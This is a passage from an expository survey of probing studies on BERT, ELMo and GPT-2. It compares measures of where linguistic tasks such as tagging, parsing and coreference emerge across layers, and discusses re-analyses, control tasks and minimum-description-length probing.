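Here *h*₀ to *h*₁₂ are the word's vectors at the 13 layers, and γ is a learned number that scales the result. The mixing weights *s*₀ to *s*₁₂ come from applying a softmax to 13 learned numbers, so they are positive and sum to one. The probe learns one set of weights per task. Their centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

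centre of gravity = 0 × *s*₀ + 1 × *s*₁ + … + 12 × *s*₁₂

The second measure requires a series of probes. The first reads only layer 0, the next a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on until the last reads all the layers. The differential score of a layer is the rise in F1 when that layer joins the mixture:

Δₙ = F1(layers 0 to *n*) − F1(layers 0 to *n* − 1)

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these rises:

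expected layer = (1 × Δ₁ + 2 × Δ₂ + … + 12 × Δ₁₂) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₂)

This is roughly the average layer at which the probe starts to correctly label examples that need context. A hypothetical model with four layers above layer 0 shows how the two measures work.

| Layer | F1 using layers up to this one | Differential score | Mixing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
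| 2 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.2 |

The expected layer is (1 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.02 + 4 × 0) / 0.14 = 0.22 / 0.14 = 1.57. The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.5.

The two numbers differ by almost a whole layer for the same task because they measure different things. The expected layer counts only the improvement each layer adds over the layers below it. Layer 1 counts most because the probe can already solve the easier examples there. The mixing weights come from a probe that has access to all the layers from the start. If layer 3 represents both easy and hard examples well, the probe gains little from using layer 1, so layer 3 can have the largest weight even though it adds only two points.

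Small changes in the scores can shift the expected layer noticeably. An F1 of 0.95 instead of 0.94 at layer 4 would raise the expected layer to 1.73, and an F1 of 0.93 would lower it to 1.38. The effect is larger for tasks where context improves the score little overall, such as proto-roles.

Very different sets of weights can have the same centre of gravity. In the invented model, equal weights on all five layers would give 2, and so would putting all the weight on layer 2. To distinguish such cases, Tenney and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from equal weights. This is 0 when the weights are equal and highest when one layer has all the weight. For the invented weights it is 0.2 bits, out of a possible 2.3, so they are only weakly concentrated. The weights also depend on the size of the numbers in each layer's vectors, since a layer with smaller numbers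 needs a larger weight to contribute as much.

### The order of tasks in BERT

For the 24-layer BERT-large, Tenney and colleagues obtained these values:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Named entities | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Dependencies | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Relations | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
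| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |

By expected layer, parts of speech come first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order by centre of gravity is the same, except that dependencies and semantic roles narrowly swap places. The evidence for the order is much stronger at the two ends than in the middle. On both measures, coreference is at least four layers above parts of speech, but the centres of gravity for constituents, entities, dependencies and semantic roles are all within one layer of each other.

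Named entities have no clear place in the sequence. The paper's abstract lists them after parsing, but their expected layer is lower than that of dependencies, and the results section leaves them out of the order. Many names get the right label at layer 1, and small improvements continue far up the network. Tenney and colleagues suggest that some of the later gains come from fine distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a place or an organisation. The expected layer of 4.6 is thus an average of many early successes and later ones spread over many layers, and few names may become recognisable near layer 4 or 5.

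Relations and proto-roles have no clear location. Their scores keep rising through nearly all the layers, which gives them late expected layers. But their mixing weights are almost equal, so their centres of gravity are close to 12, the value for exactly equal weights. Coreference has a similar expected layer, but its weights are concentrated in the upper half of the network. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT represents relations and proto-roles poorly or whether information about meaning is inherently harder to localise.

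On most tasks, the largest gains in F1 come in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many labels from a word and its neighbours. The largest weights tend to fall on or just above the last layers that still improve the score, as in the invented example. The same experiment can therefore fairly be read as placing parts of speech at layer 3, based on the gains in F1, or at layer 12, based on the mixing weights.

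BERT-base shows the same general order. Tenney and colleagues describe a "stretching effect": information for a task tends to concentrate at the same relative depth in BERT-base and BERT-large, so layer 6 of 12 corresponds to layer 12 of 24. A task that needed a fixed number of processing steps would appear at the same layer number in both models, so the effect suggests that training spreads the processing over however many layers the network has.

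A later study, *Derivational Probing* (2025), gives less support to proportional stretching. It combines the expected layer with a probe that reconstructs a sentence's dependency tree from distances between word vectors. In both sizes of BERT, links inside a subject or object phrase, such as the one between "wonderful" and "film", have lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. But the expected layers are only slightly higher in BERT-large than in BERT-base, whereas proportional stretching would roughly double them. Proportional stretching may describe the layers a full probe relies on better than the layers where its score first rises.

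ELMo has too few layers to show a comparable sequence. Its mixing weights are largest at layer 1 for every task. This agrees with Liu and colleagues, who found that layer 1 was best for almost all of their tasks.

The choice of probe can also change the order. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) calculated centres of gravity for GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer that reads only from left to right. A probe like the one Tenney and colleagues used gave the same order as in BERT, but a linear probe and a method that prompts GPT-2 itself to produce the label gave different orders. For those two methods, however, Li and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that each task needed instead of learning mixing weights, so the probe was not the only thing that changed.

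Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduce the results on BERT-base but argue that the pipeline order partly reflects how many words each task's examples span. Niu and colleagues question whether the results give that order enough statistical support.

### Changing labels within a sentence

Individual sentences may not follow the average order, so Tenney and colleagues traced some through BERT-base, using the series of probes that read progressively more layers. They took the sentences from OntoNotes, where the same text is labeled for five of the tasks. They used a heuristic to pick out ambiguous sentences, because probes get many words right from layer 0 onwards.

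One example sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" is slang for "beat" and "toronto" is a sports team. At first the entity probe labels "toronto" as a place. On their conference poster, Tenney and colleagues report that this label changes to organisation over layers 3 to 7, whereas the semantic role probe settles by layer 2 or 3 on ARG1, here the team that was beaten. The role is settled before the final entity type, which reverses the pipeline order. Tenney and colleagues interpret this as BERT using the role to correct the entity type.

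The timing is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't establish it. The role probe receives the vectors for both "smoked" and "toronto", while the entity probe receives only the vector for "toronto". So the role probe can use the verb at layer 0, before any information has moved between the words, and may settle earlier for that reason alone.

Another sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is the name of a television network. The text is in lower case, so no capital letter marks "today" as part of a name. In the lowest layers, the probes label "today" as a common noun, a date and an expression of time. The part-of-speech label changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The probes give substantial probability to the role of agent only in layers 6 to 9.

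These changes follow the pipeline order, but unlike in a classical pipeline, the early mistake about "today" does not carry through to the later stages. Both sentences are selected examples, so they show that such revisions occur but not how common they are.

Tenney and colleagues call their study exploratory and note that it covers mainly one kind of model. They also acknowledge that probes can miss patterns and cannot show how the model uses the patterns they find, so they recommend combining probing with tests of the model's behaviour.

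### Dutch and multilingual BERT

To test whether English BERT could also be a special case, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, applied edge probing to Dutch text. They compared BERTje, a BERT model trained on Dutch, with multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Both have 12 layers above layer 0. The tasks covered parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference across six datasets. At every layer, they trained one probe on that layer alone and another on a mixture of that layer and all the layers below it.

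De Vries and colleagues found roughly the same order as in English, which they summarise as parts of speech, then named entities, then dependencies and coreference. They too place entities before dependencies, but the evidence for the position of named entities is weak because accuracy on that task ranges only from 97.9% to 99.1%. The range is narrow partly because the examples include words that are not names. Coreference accuracy varies much more, from 63.0% to 72.9%.

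The largest mixing weights fall between layers 5 and 9, and multilingual BERT peaks at a lower layer than BERTje on every task. De Vries and colleagues suggest that multilingual BERT has to start preparing its output earlier because it has a large vocabulary and covers many languages. They didn't test this explanation, but the result shows that a layer number from one model may not apply to another, even when both have the same number of layers.

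BERTje's probes also give more weight to layer 0 than multilingual BERT's do on every task except coreference, probably because multilingual BERT shares its word pieces among languages. A piece that is unambiguous in Dutch may mean something else in German or English, so its layer 0 vector is less reliable in multilingual BERT.

Sometimes adding a layer improved the mixture even though that layer scored lower on its own than the one below it. The layer must have made some new information available while making other information harder to extract. Single-layer scores show only the net effect of these two changes.

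De Vries and colleagues examined which words the part-of-speech probes got wrong. They had 26 single-layer probes, one for each of the 13 layers in each model. All 26 were right on the same 85% of the test words, and at least one probe mislabelled each of the remaining 1,720.

Among these harder words, accuracy changed across layers in different ways for different parts of speech. For closed classes such as determiners and pronouns, which seldom gain new members, it rose over about six layers and then stayed level. Nouns and proper nouns reached high scores early and changed little afterwards, while accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the upper layers. BERTje's average for open classes, which peaks at layer 6, combines these quite different patterns for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

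The mistakes also changed with depth. Probes on the lower layers more often confused verbs with determiners, while those on the upper layers more often confused nouns with adjectives. In one sentence, multilingual BERT's probes mislabelled the conjunction "maar" ("but") as an adverb at layers 3 to 7 but labelled it correctly at the layers below and above. BERTje's probes made the same mistake at layers 4, 5 and 10.

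Each layer has its own probe, so an isolated error like the one at layer 10 could be an accident of training. An error that recurs across consecutive layers is harder to explain that way. BERTje's probes, for instance, label the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as a proper noun at five consecutive layers between 4 and 9, and the word does resemble a name in meaning. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the middle layers sometimes group words by properties other than part of speech. They recommend that anyone who uses the vectors of a frozen model combine several layers instead of choosing the one with the best average score.

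## Re-analyses of the pipeline order

Tenney and colleagues compared tasks by their average layer, and Jawahar and colleagues compared them by their best layer. In 2021 and 2022, three groups re-examined BERT or the published scores to see whether the order of the tasks depends on the examples in the datasets or on how the results were summarised.

### Long and short examples

Slobodkin and colleagues define an example's context length as the length of the shortest span a model must process to make the prediction. For a named entity, that span is the name itself, so "Disney" has a context length of one. For a dependency, the span runs from one linked word to the other, so linking "film" to "made" in "made a wonderful film" has a context length of four.

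The agreement test with misleading nouns suggests that longer examples need higher layers. If so, a task's expected layer depends partly on how many long examples its dataset contains. Slobodkin and colleagues grouped the examples by context length and found that entities had a higher expected layer than dependencies in every length range. But entities had a lower expected layer than dependencies when the two tasks had different mixes of lengths.

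This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses in the overall average. The invented figures below show how it happens. In them, context improves the score equally for short and long examples, so each overall figure is a plain average over the examples.

| Task | Share of short examples | Expected layer, short | Expected layer, long | Expected layer, overall |
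|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 20% | 2 | 5 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4 |
| Named entities | 90% | 3 | 7 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.4 |

Named entities appear in later layers than dependencies, both among the short examples and among the long ones. When all the examples are combined, entities appear a whole layer earlier than dependencies, because long examples appear in later layers than short ones, and most names are short while most of these dependencies are long.

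To separate the effect of the task from the effect of length, Slobodkin and colleagues use the natural direct effect, a quantity from the statistics of cause and effect. It is the change in expected layer that would result from switching the task from dependencies to entities while keeping the lengths found in the dependency data:

natural direct effect = Σ *P*(*c* | dependencies) × [*E*(*c*, entities) − *E*(*c*, dependencies)]

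The sum runs over the length ranges *c*. *P* is the share of dependency examples in a range, and *E* is a task's expected layer within that range. For the invented data, the result is 0.2 × (3 − 2) + 0.8 × (7 − 5) = 1.8 layers. Using the lengths of the names instead would give 1.1 layers. The size of the effect therefore depends on which task's lengths are used, but it stays positive as long as entities have the later expected layer in every range.

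Tenney and colleagues' expected layers place named entities before parsing. Comparing examples of equal length reverses this order, so parsing comes first, as in the classical pipeline.

By changing only the mix of context lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks from the same model, about 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings. The choice of examples can therefore change the order a great deal, though it can't produce just any order. They recommend controlling for factors like context length whenever researchers compare tasks, and they present it as a test case because other properties of the data could have similar effects.

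A study of where BERT makes dependencies available in ordinary text should use ordinary lengths, because the distance between the words is part of what makes dependencies hard. Correcting for length matters for the stronger claim that the kind of analysis itself determines which analysis BERT does first.

Examples with the same context length can also differ in difficulty. The entity type of "Disney" may depend on a later "it" outside the name, so a context length of one understates what the model has to process. A five-word name often includes a revealing word such as "university", while a dependency across five words may offer no such clue.

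### Surface tasks and the rest

Niu and colleagues revisited the ten sentence-level tasks of Jawahar and colleagues. They ranked the surface, syntactic and semantic groups 1, 2 and 3, and used Kendall's τ to compare these ranks with each task's best layer. Kendall's τ is calculated over pairs of tasks. It is 1 if all the pairs are in the expected order, −1 if all are reversed, and 0 if there are equal numbers of each.

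For all ten tasks, τ is 0.596, but it falls to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, because all 16 pairs of a surface and a non-surface task are in the expected order. Of the 15 pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, eight are in the expected order, three are reversed and four share a best layer.

Niu and colleagues also tried giving every task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. τ then drops to 0.049 for the syntactic and semantic tasks, with eight pairs in order and seven reversed. Tense moves from layer 9 to layer 5, where its accuracy is only half a point lower.

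The result depends heavily on which tasks count as semantic. In a footnote, Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense, subject number and object number are arguably syntactic. Moving those three tasks into the syntactic group raises τ for the eight tasks from 0.269 to 0.60, and from 0.049 to 0.55 when every task has its own layer. No pair is then reversed on best layers.

That result supports Jawahar and colleagues' conclusion better than their own grouping does. But it leaves only two semantic tasks, which are too few to establish where BERT holds meaning. Only the surface tasks keep their position in the order under both groupings and both ways of assigning layers.

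### Two averages that disagree

Niu and colleagues then ranked the eight edge-probing tasks from parts of speech to relations and calculated how well each of the two summary measures for BERT-large correlates with that ranking. The expected layer correlates very strongly (*r* = 0.933, *p* = 0.0005). The centre of gravity correlates weakly (*r* = 0.319), and with only eight tasks a correlation at least that large would arise by chance 44% of the time.

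Two tasks outside the pipeline, proto-roles and relations, cause most of this disagreement. They are at the end of the ranking, but their mixing weights are nearly equal across layers, which puts their centres of gravity close to the middle layer. Without these two tasks, the published values give a correlation of about 0.86 for the centre of gravity and 0.89 for the expected layer. Much of that agreement comes from parts of speech at one end and coreference at the other.

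Niu and colleagues reject the expected layer despite its strong correlation, partly because layer numbers are ordinal data. The numbers give the order of the layers, but the step from layer 4 to 5 may not involve as much processing as the step from 7 to 8, so an average of layer numbers has no clear meaning. This objection is fair but not decisive, because layer numbers do count real steps of computation, and an average number of steps can be useful even if the steps differ in size.

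Their other, stronger reason is that the largest single gain in F1 comes within the first four layers in all eight tasks, and at layer 1 in six of them. A high expected layer therefore reflects many small gains spread over the upper layers, each multiplied by a large layer number. It can't mean that most of the improvement happens there.

Two invented tasks in a 24-layer model show the size of the effect. Suppose 80% of the first task's total gain comes at layer 1 and the other 20% is spread evenly across all 24 layers. The average layer number is 12.5, so the expected layer is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 3.3. If only 25% of the second task's gain comes at layer 1 and the rest is spread evenly across all 24 layers, its expected layer is 9.6. These values are close to those reported for parts of speech (3.4) and coreference (9.5), although neither invented task gains more at layer 3 or layer 10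 than at any other layer after the first.

Niu and colleagues found a similar link in the real scores. They measured how far each task's gains depart from an even spread across the layers, and found smaller departures for tasks later in the pipeline (*r* = −0.869). A task's expected layer may therefore reflect how evenly its gains are spread as much as how deep in the model the task is handled.

They also tried a measure that doesn't average layer numbers. Since the original paper shows the gains only as bars without values, they ranked the 24 layers by bar height and correlated the ranking with depth. Kendall's τ is positive for every task, which means that gains tend to shrink towards the top. It is highest for parts of speech (0.659) and lowest for relations (0.261), and across the eight tasks it still follows the pipeline order fairly closely (*r* = −0.793, *p* = 0.02). The tasks therefore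 keep much the same order without the questionable average, but the order now reflects how quickly their gains shrink.

A further problem is that scores sometimes fall when a probe reads one more layer. They never should, because the probe still has access to everything the previous probe had. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the new layer adds distracting features, which the probe overfits in training. Niu and colleagues reply that the scores then depend on both what a layer contains and how well a particular probe generalises, and that the two are hard to separate.

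They call the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive". They argue that the scores are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information being present in parallel throughout all the layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread. The early gains are evidence against a strict pipeline, in which later tasks should improve little until earlier ones are nearly complete. But this parallel arrangement alone would not explain why the mixing weights for coreference are concentrated in the upper half of BERT-large.

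### A probe over layers and word positions

Tenney and colleagues learned one set of mixing weights per task and applied it to every sentence. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc, whose weights can vary between sentences and cover positions in the sentence as well as layers.

GridLoc runs a small recurrent network over the sentence's vectors at each layer to give every position a weight. It uses these weights to average the positions into one vector per layer. It then computes a second set of weights to average the layers, and a small neural network predicts the label from the result. A large weight on a layer or a position suggests that the information there was useful for predicting the label.

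Niu and colleagues ran GridLoc on BERT-base with the same ten sentence-level tasks. They trained it with 20 random seeds and recorded the weights after each of 30 passes through the training data, giving 600 measurements per task. Surface tasks again had their largest weights in lower layers, while syntactic and semantic tasks overlapped. Kendall's τ was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

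GridLoc's result strengthens the case that surface information sits in the lower layers. Jawahar and colleagues probed only the opening [CLS] token, whereas GridLoc could read any position and still gave more weight to the lower layers for surface tasks.

However, the layer weights varied a good deal across sentences. For six of the ten tasks, the position of the most heavily weighted layer had a standard deviation of more than one layer, and for tense it was 2.4 layers. The amount of variation also depended on the random seed. For detecting swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers in one run and 0.8 in another. In one run on the replaced-word task, the average weights did not settle until about the fifteenth pass through the data. A layer profile from a single training run may therefore partly reflect the seed and when training stopped.

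The weights on positions were much steadier. For nine of the ten tasks, the probe usually picked the same position at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense. It used the word itself to identify which word a sentence contains, and the verb, or the word piece with the ending, to identify tense. It used the conjunction between clauses to detect swapped clauses, and the opening marker to predict sentence length.

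Tree depth was the exception, because the probe used different kinds of words at different layers. The layer averaged 3.2 when the probe relied most on a preposition, 5.0 when it relied most on a verb, and 7.3 when it relied most on a noun. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that information from a single pipeline stage, the part of speech, occupies different layers depending on the word. The result doesn't establish this, because the weights show where prepositions and nouns were useful for predicting tree depth, and BERT may make their part of speech available at other layers. Niu and colleagues also say it is unclear how the pattern relates to tree depth.

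Researchers disagree about whether weights like GridLoc's reliably indicate importance. The recurrent network that computes them can also combine information across the whole sentence, so the probe itself may do some of the analysis attributed to BERT.

### Gains over the previous layer

Kunz and Kuhlmann questioned assigning a task to the layer where probe performance peaks. In a real pipeline, the tagger's position is the point where it adds the tags, even if later programs keep using them. By the same reasoning, a task belongs at the layer where its information first becomes available, even if a probe does slightly better at a higher layer.

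A simple way to find that layer is to subtract the accuracy at the layer below from the accuracy at each layer. But this hides gains that losses cancel out, so Kunz and Kuhlmann also train a probe on the vectors of both layers, joined end to end:

gain at layer *i* = accuracy(layers *i* and *i* − 1) − accuracy(layer *i* − 1)

To compare tasks, they set negative gains to zero and divide each layer's gain by the total gain across all layers. If the only gains were 6 points at layer 1, 3 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 5, the shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

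They tested two pairs of tasks, each with an expected order. In the first pair, the probe predicted parts of speech, and they scored words with usual and unusual tags separately. Unusual tags should come later because they depend on context. In the second pair, the probe predicted how many places away a word's head was, or how many places away the head's own head was. The head's own head should come later because finding it requires following two links. They used separate BERT models for English, Czech, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish, and trained the probes on 1,000 sentences per language with ten seeds. The table shows averages over the seven models.

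| Task | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain | Share of gain from layer 1 | Share from layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tags | 3.6 | 2.1 | 24% | 76% |
| Unusual tags | 6.1 | 1.3 | 35% | 77% |
| Head | 6.1 | 2.1 | 20% | 67% |
| Head of the head | 6.7 | 2.0 | 16% | 61% |

Both pairs of tasks are in the expected order when ranked by highest accuracy. When ranked by gain, the tagging pair is reversed, and unusual tags emerge earlier than usual ones. The second pair keeps its order when ranked by shares, but its two tasks are almost level when ranked by the layer with the largest gain.

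The reversal makes sense because many unusual tags require little context. At layer 0, a probe tends to tag "film" as a noun, its usual tag, even when it is a verb. In "to film a scene", the word "to" is enough to correct the error, and layer 1 is the first layer that can include information from neighbouring words. Usual tags are mostly right at layer 0, so the gains at every later layer are small.

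For all four tasks, well over half of the total gain comes from the first three layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the most important features for these tasks are "surprisingly shallow". Tenney and colleagues likewise attributed the early gains in their scores to shortcuts. If they are right, the layer with the largest gain may show only where the easy examples become solvable, and not the deeper processing that the hard ones need.

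The failed pair also doesn't directly test the pipeline, since usual and unusual tags belong to the same stage. Kunz and Kuhlmann don't compare tagging with head prediction because the tasks have different forms. Although this difference limits the comparison, the shares from layers 1 to 3 fall from about 76% for tags to 67% for heads and 61% for the head of the head, which is the order expected from a pipeline.

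The averages hide large differences between models. Layer 1 supplies 52% of the gain on unusual tags in the Swedish model but only 3% in the Turkish one. The layer with the highest accuracy on those tags ranges from layer 4 in the Finnish model to layer 11 in the German one. The models differ in training data and other details as well as in language, so the cause is unknown. Even the finding that heads come before heads of heads, measured by the first three layers, holds in only five of the seven models.

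Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that their method assumes steady progress from layer to layer. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so information can pass through one layer and become readable only in a later one. If a task's accuracy fell and then recovered for this reason, the method would count each recovery as a new gain.

### A defence of the original order

The pipeline claim is most defensible as a claim about averages. In ordinary text, a probe needs higher layers of BERT, on average, to recover coreference well than to recover parts of speech well. Both of Tenney and colleagues' measures support this, though they have different faults. De Vries and colleagues found the same two tasks at opposite ends of the order in Dutch.

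Tenney and colleagues also anticipated several objections. They called the study exploratory, reported that most gains came early, and showed sentences in which a later stage seemed to settle before an earlier one. De Vries and colleagues add that information is more spread across layers than performance peaks suggest, so a neatly ordered pipeline "is not completely correct". These findings are consistent with a pipeline order that holds on average, but they rule out separate stages that each finish before the next begins.

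The order in between is much less certain. Whether dependencies come before entities depends on the lengths of the examples. Whether syntax comes before meaning in the sentence-level tasks depends on how researchers classify tense and number. Relations and proto-roles move from the top of the order to near the bottom when researchers rank tasks by centre of gravity instead of expected layer.

Even the gap between parts of speech and coreference can be explained without a pipeline. A tagged word always has a context length of one, while two expressions that refer to the same thing take up at least two words and are often far apart. Since no examples of the two tasks have the same context length, the correction that Slobodkin and colleagues propose can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of distance.

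## Separating what the layer holds from what the probe learns

A probe may score well by learning the task itself, for instance by memorising each word's usual tag, instead of reading the answer from the layer. The arguments over the pipeline order mostly rely on scores that aren't corrected for this. Researchers have proposed several corrections, but these give different best layers for parts of speech.

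### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on meaningless labels. They drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. They drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in real text, so that common tags stay common. An invented sentence shows the difference:

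| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| They | pronoun | preposition |
| film | verb | adverb |
| a | determiner | noun |
| short | adjective | verb |
| film | noun | adverb |

In the real task, the probe needs context to tell the two uses of "film" apart. The control task tags both as adverbs, which nothing about grammar or meaning predicts, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets all five real tags right and three of the five control tags, its selectivity is 100 − 60 = 40 points.

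Hewitt and Liang trained several probes on layer 1 of ELMo, using the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes tag real text about equally well, but those with 1,000 hidden units also learn about 93% of the random tags, so their high accuracy on real text is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe memorises many of the random tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on real text and makes the probe much more selective, meaning that it does much better on real tags than on random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is often used to restrain probes,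 did not make the tagging probes more selective.

The probes also made different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often mistagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe combines two clues, that the word is part of a name and that it ends in "-s", to make a distinction that ELMo may not make. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) instead expect the larger probe to give a less misleading picture of the vectors, because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

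### ELMo's two layers change places

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's layers. They included an untrained network, which passes ELMo's layer 0 vectors through an LSTM with random weights.

| Vectors | Linear probe, real tags | Linear probe, control tags | Selectivity | Selectivity with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | **97.2** | 71.2 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
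| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | **31.4** | **8.8** |

Layer 1 leads by 0.6 points on part-of-speech tagging accuracy, but layer 2 leads by 5.4 points on selectivity. The reversal comes almost entirely from the control task, where the linear probe scores six points lower on layer 2. Words are harder to identify from layer 2, so a probe on that layer can rely less on word identity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1's small lead in tagging may come from word identity rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

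That may explain the lead, but it doesn't show that layer 2 holds more grammar. Any layer that makes words harder to identify gains selectivity, even if it represents parts of speech no better. Selectivity is more convincing in the comparison with the untrained network. That network's vectors make words much easier to identify, so accuracy alone could hide what training added. Layer 2 is only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher.

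For dependencies, the reversal depends on the probe. The task was to pick a word's head from all the words in the sentence. In the control version, each word in the vocabulary always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of the numbers in their vectors, was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (89.7% against 84.5%) and slightly more selective (6.7 against 6.2). A probe with a hidden layer was more selective on layer 2 (1.4 against −1.0).

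Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language includes having memorised its words. Li and colleagues found a further problem when they tested their method of prompting GPT-2 for labels. It scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective of their probes, although their other tests had indicated the opposite. They question whether the control score measures the probe alone, since a probe that relied only on its own capacity should learn the random tags from any vectors. Hewitt and Liang's scores support this doubt, because the same linear probe learns more random tags from layer 1 than from layer 2.

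Researchers still use control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) computes selectivity for part-of-speech probes and extends control tasks to probes that predict numbers instead of labels.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, still used a probe but measured the number of bits needed to send the tags instead of the probe's accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a text, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, Alice needs −log₂(*p*) bits to send a tag to which the probe gives probability *p*. That is 2 bits when *p* is 0.25, 1 bit when it is 0.5 and almost none when it is near 1.

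Bob has no trained probe at the start, so the total must also include the cost of getting one to him. Online coding includes it indirectly:

1. Alice sends the tags of a small first block without a probe, at log₂(*K*) bits each, where *K* is the number of possible tags.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that block, with the same random seed, so their probes are identical.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to send the next block.
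4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the tags.

The total, called the codelength, is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂(*K*) − [log₂ *p*₁(block 2) + log₂ *p*₂(block 3) + … + log₂ *p*ₛ₋₁(block *S*)]

Here *t*₁ is the number of tags in the first block and *S* is the number of blocks. The term *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the full set of correct tags in the next block. Voita and Titov used 11 blocks. The first contains 0.1% of the data, and most of the later ones double the total amount of data sent so far.

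This example uses eight words, four possible tags and two invented layers, A and B. For each block, the table gives the probability assigned to each correct tag and the block's code length.

| Block | Words already sent | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1–2 | 0 | 0.25 each, 4 bits | 0.25 each, 4 bits |
| Words 3–4 | 2 | 0.5 each, 2 bits | 0.25 each, 4 bits |
| Words 5–8 | 4 | 0.71 each, 2 bits | 0.5 each, 4 bits |
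| Total | | 8 bits | 12 bits |

In the last block, both probes can give the correct tag the highest probability, so both are 100% accurate. Layer B still has a longer codelength, because its probe needs more examples to learn and is less certain afterwards. Sending all eight tags without a probe would take 8 × log₂(4) = 16 bits. Dividing this by the codelength gives the compression, which is 2 for layer A and 1.33 for layer B. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses compression to compare BERT with other models.

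For ELMo, Voita and Titov used the same treebank and control task as Hewitt and Liang, and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Codelengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | **97.5** | 91.9 | **96** | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

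Encoding the real tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits, or 5.5 bits per word. With a probe on layer 1, it takes about a tenth of a bit per word. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags need a far longer code. The probe can predict a word's random tag only after training on that word, while real tags follow patterns that it can learn from a few examples.

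Codelength is also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, layer 1 had the higher accuracy in one run (97.48% to 97.31%) and layer 2 had the higher accuracy in another (97.48% to 97.38%). The two layers' codelengths remained clearly different.

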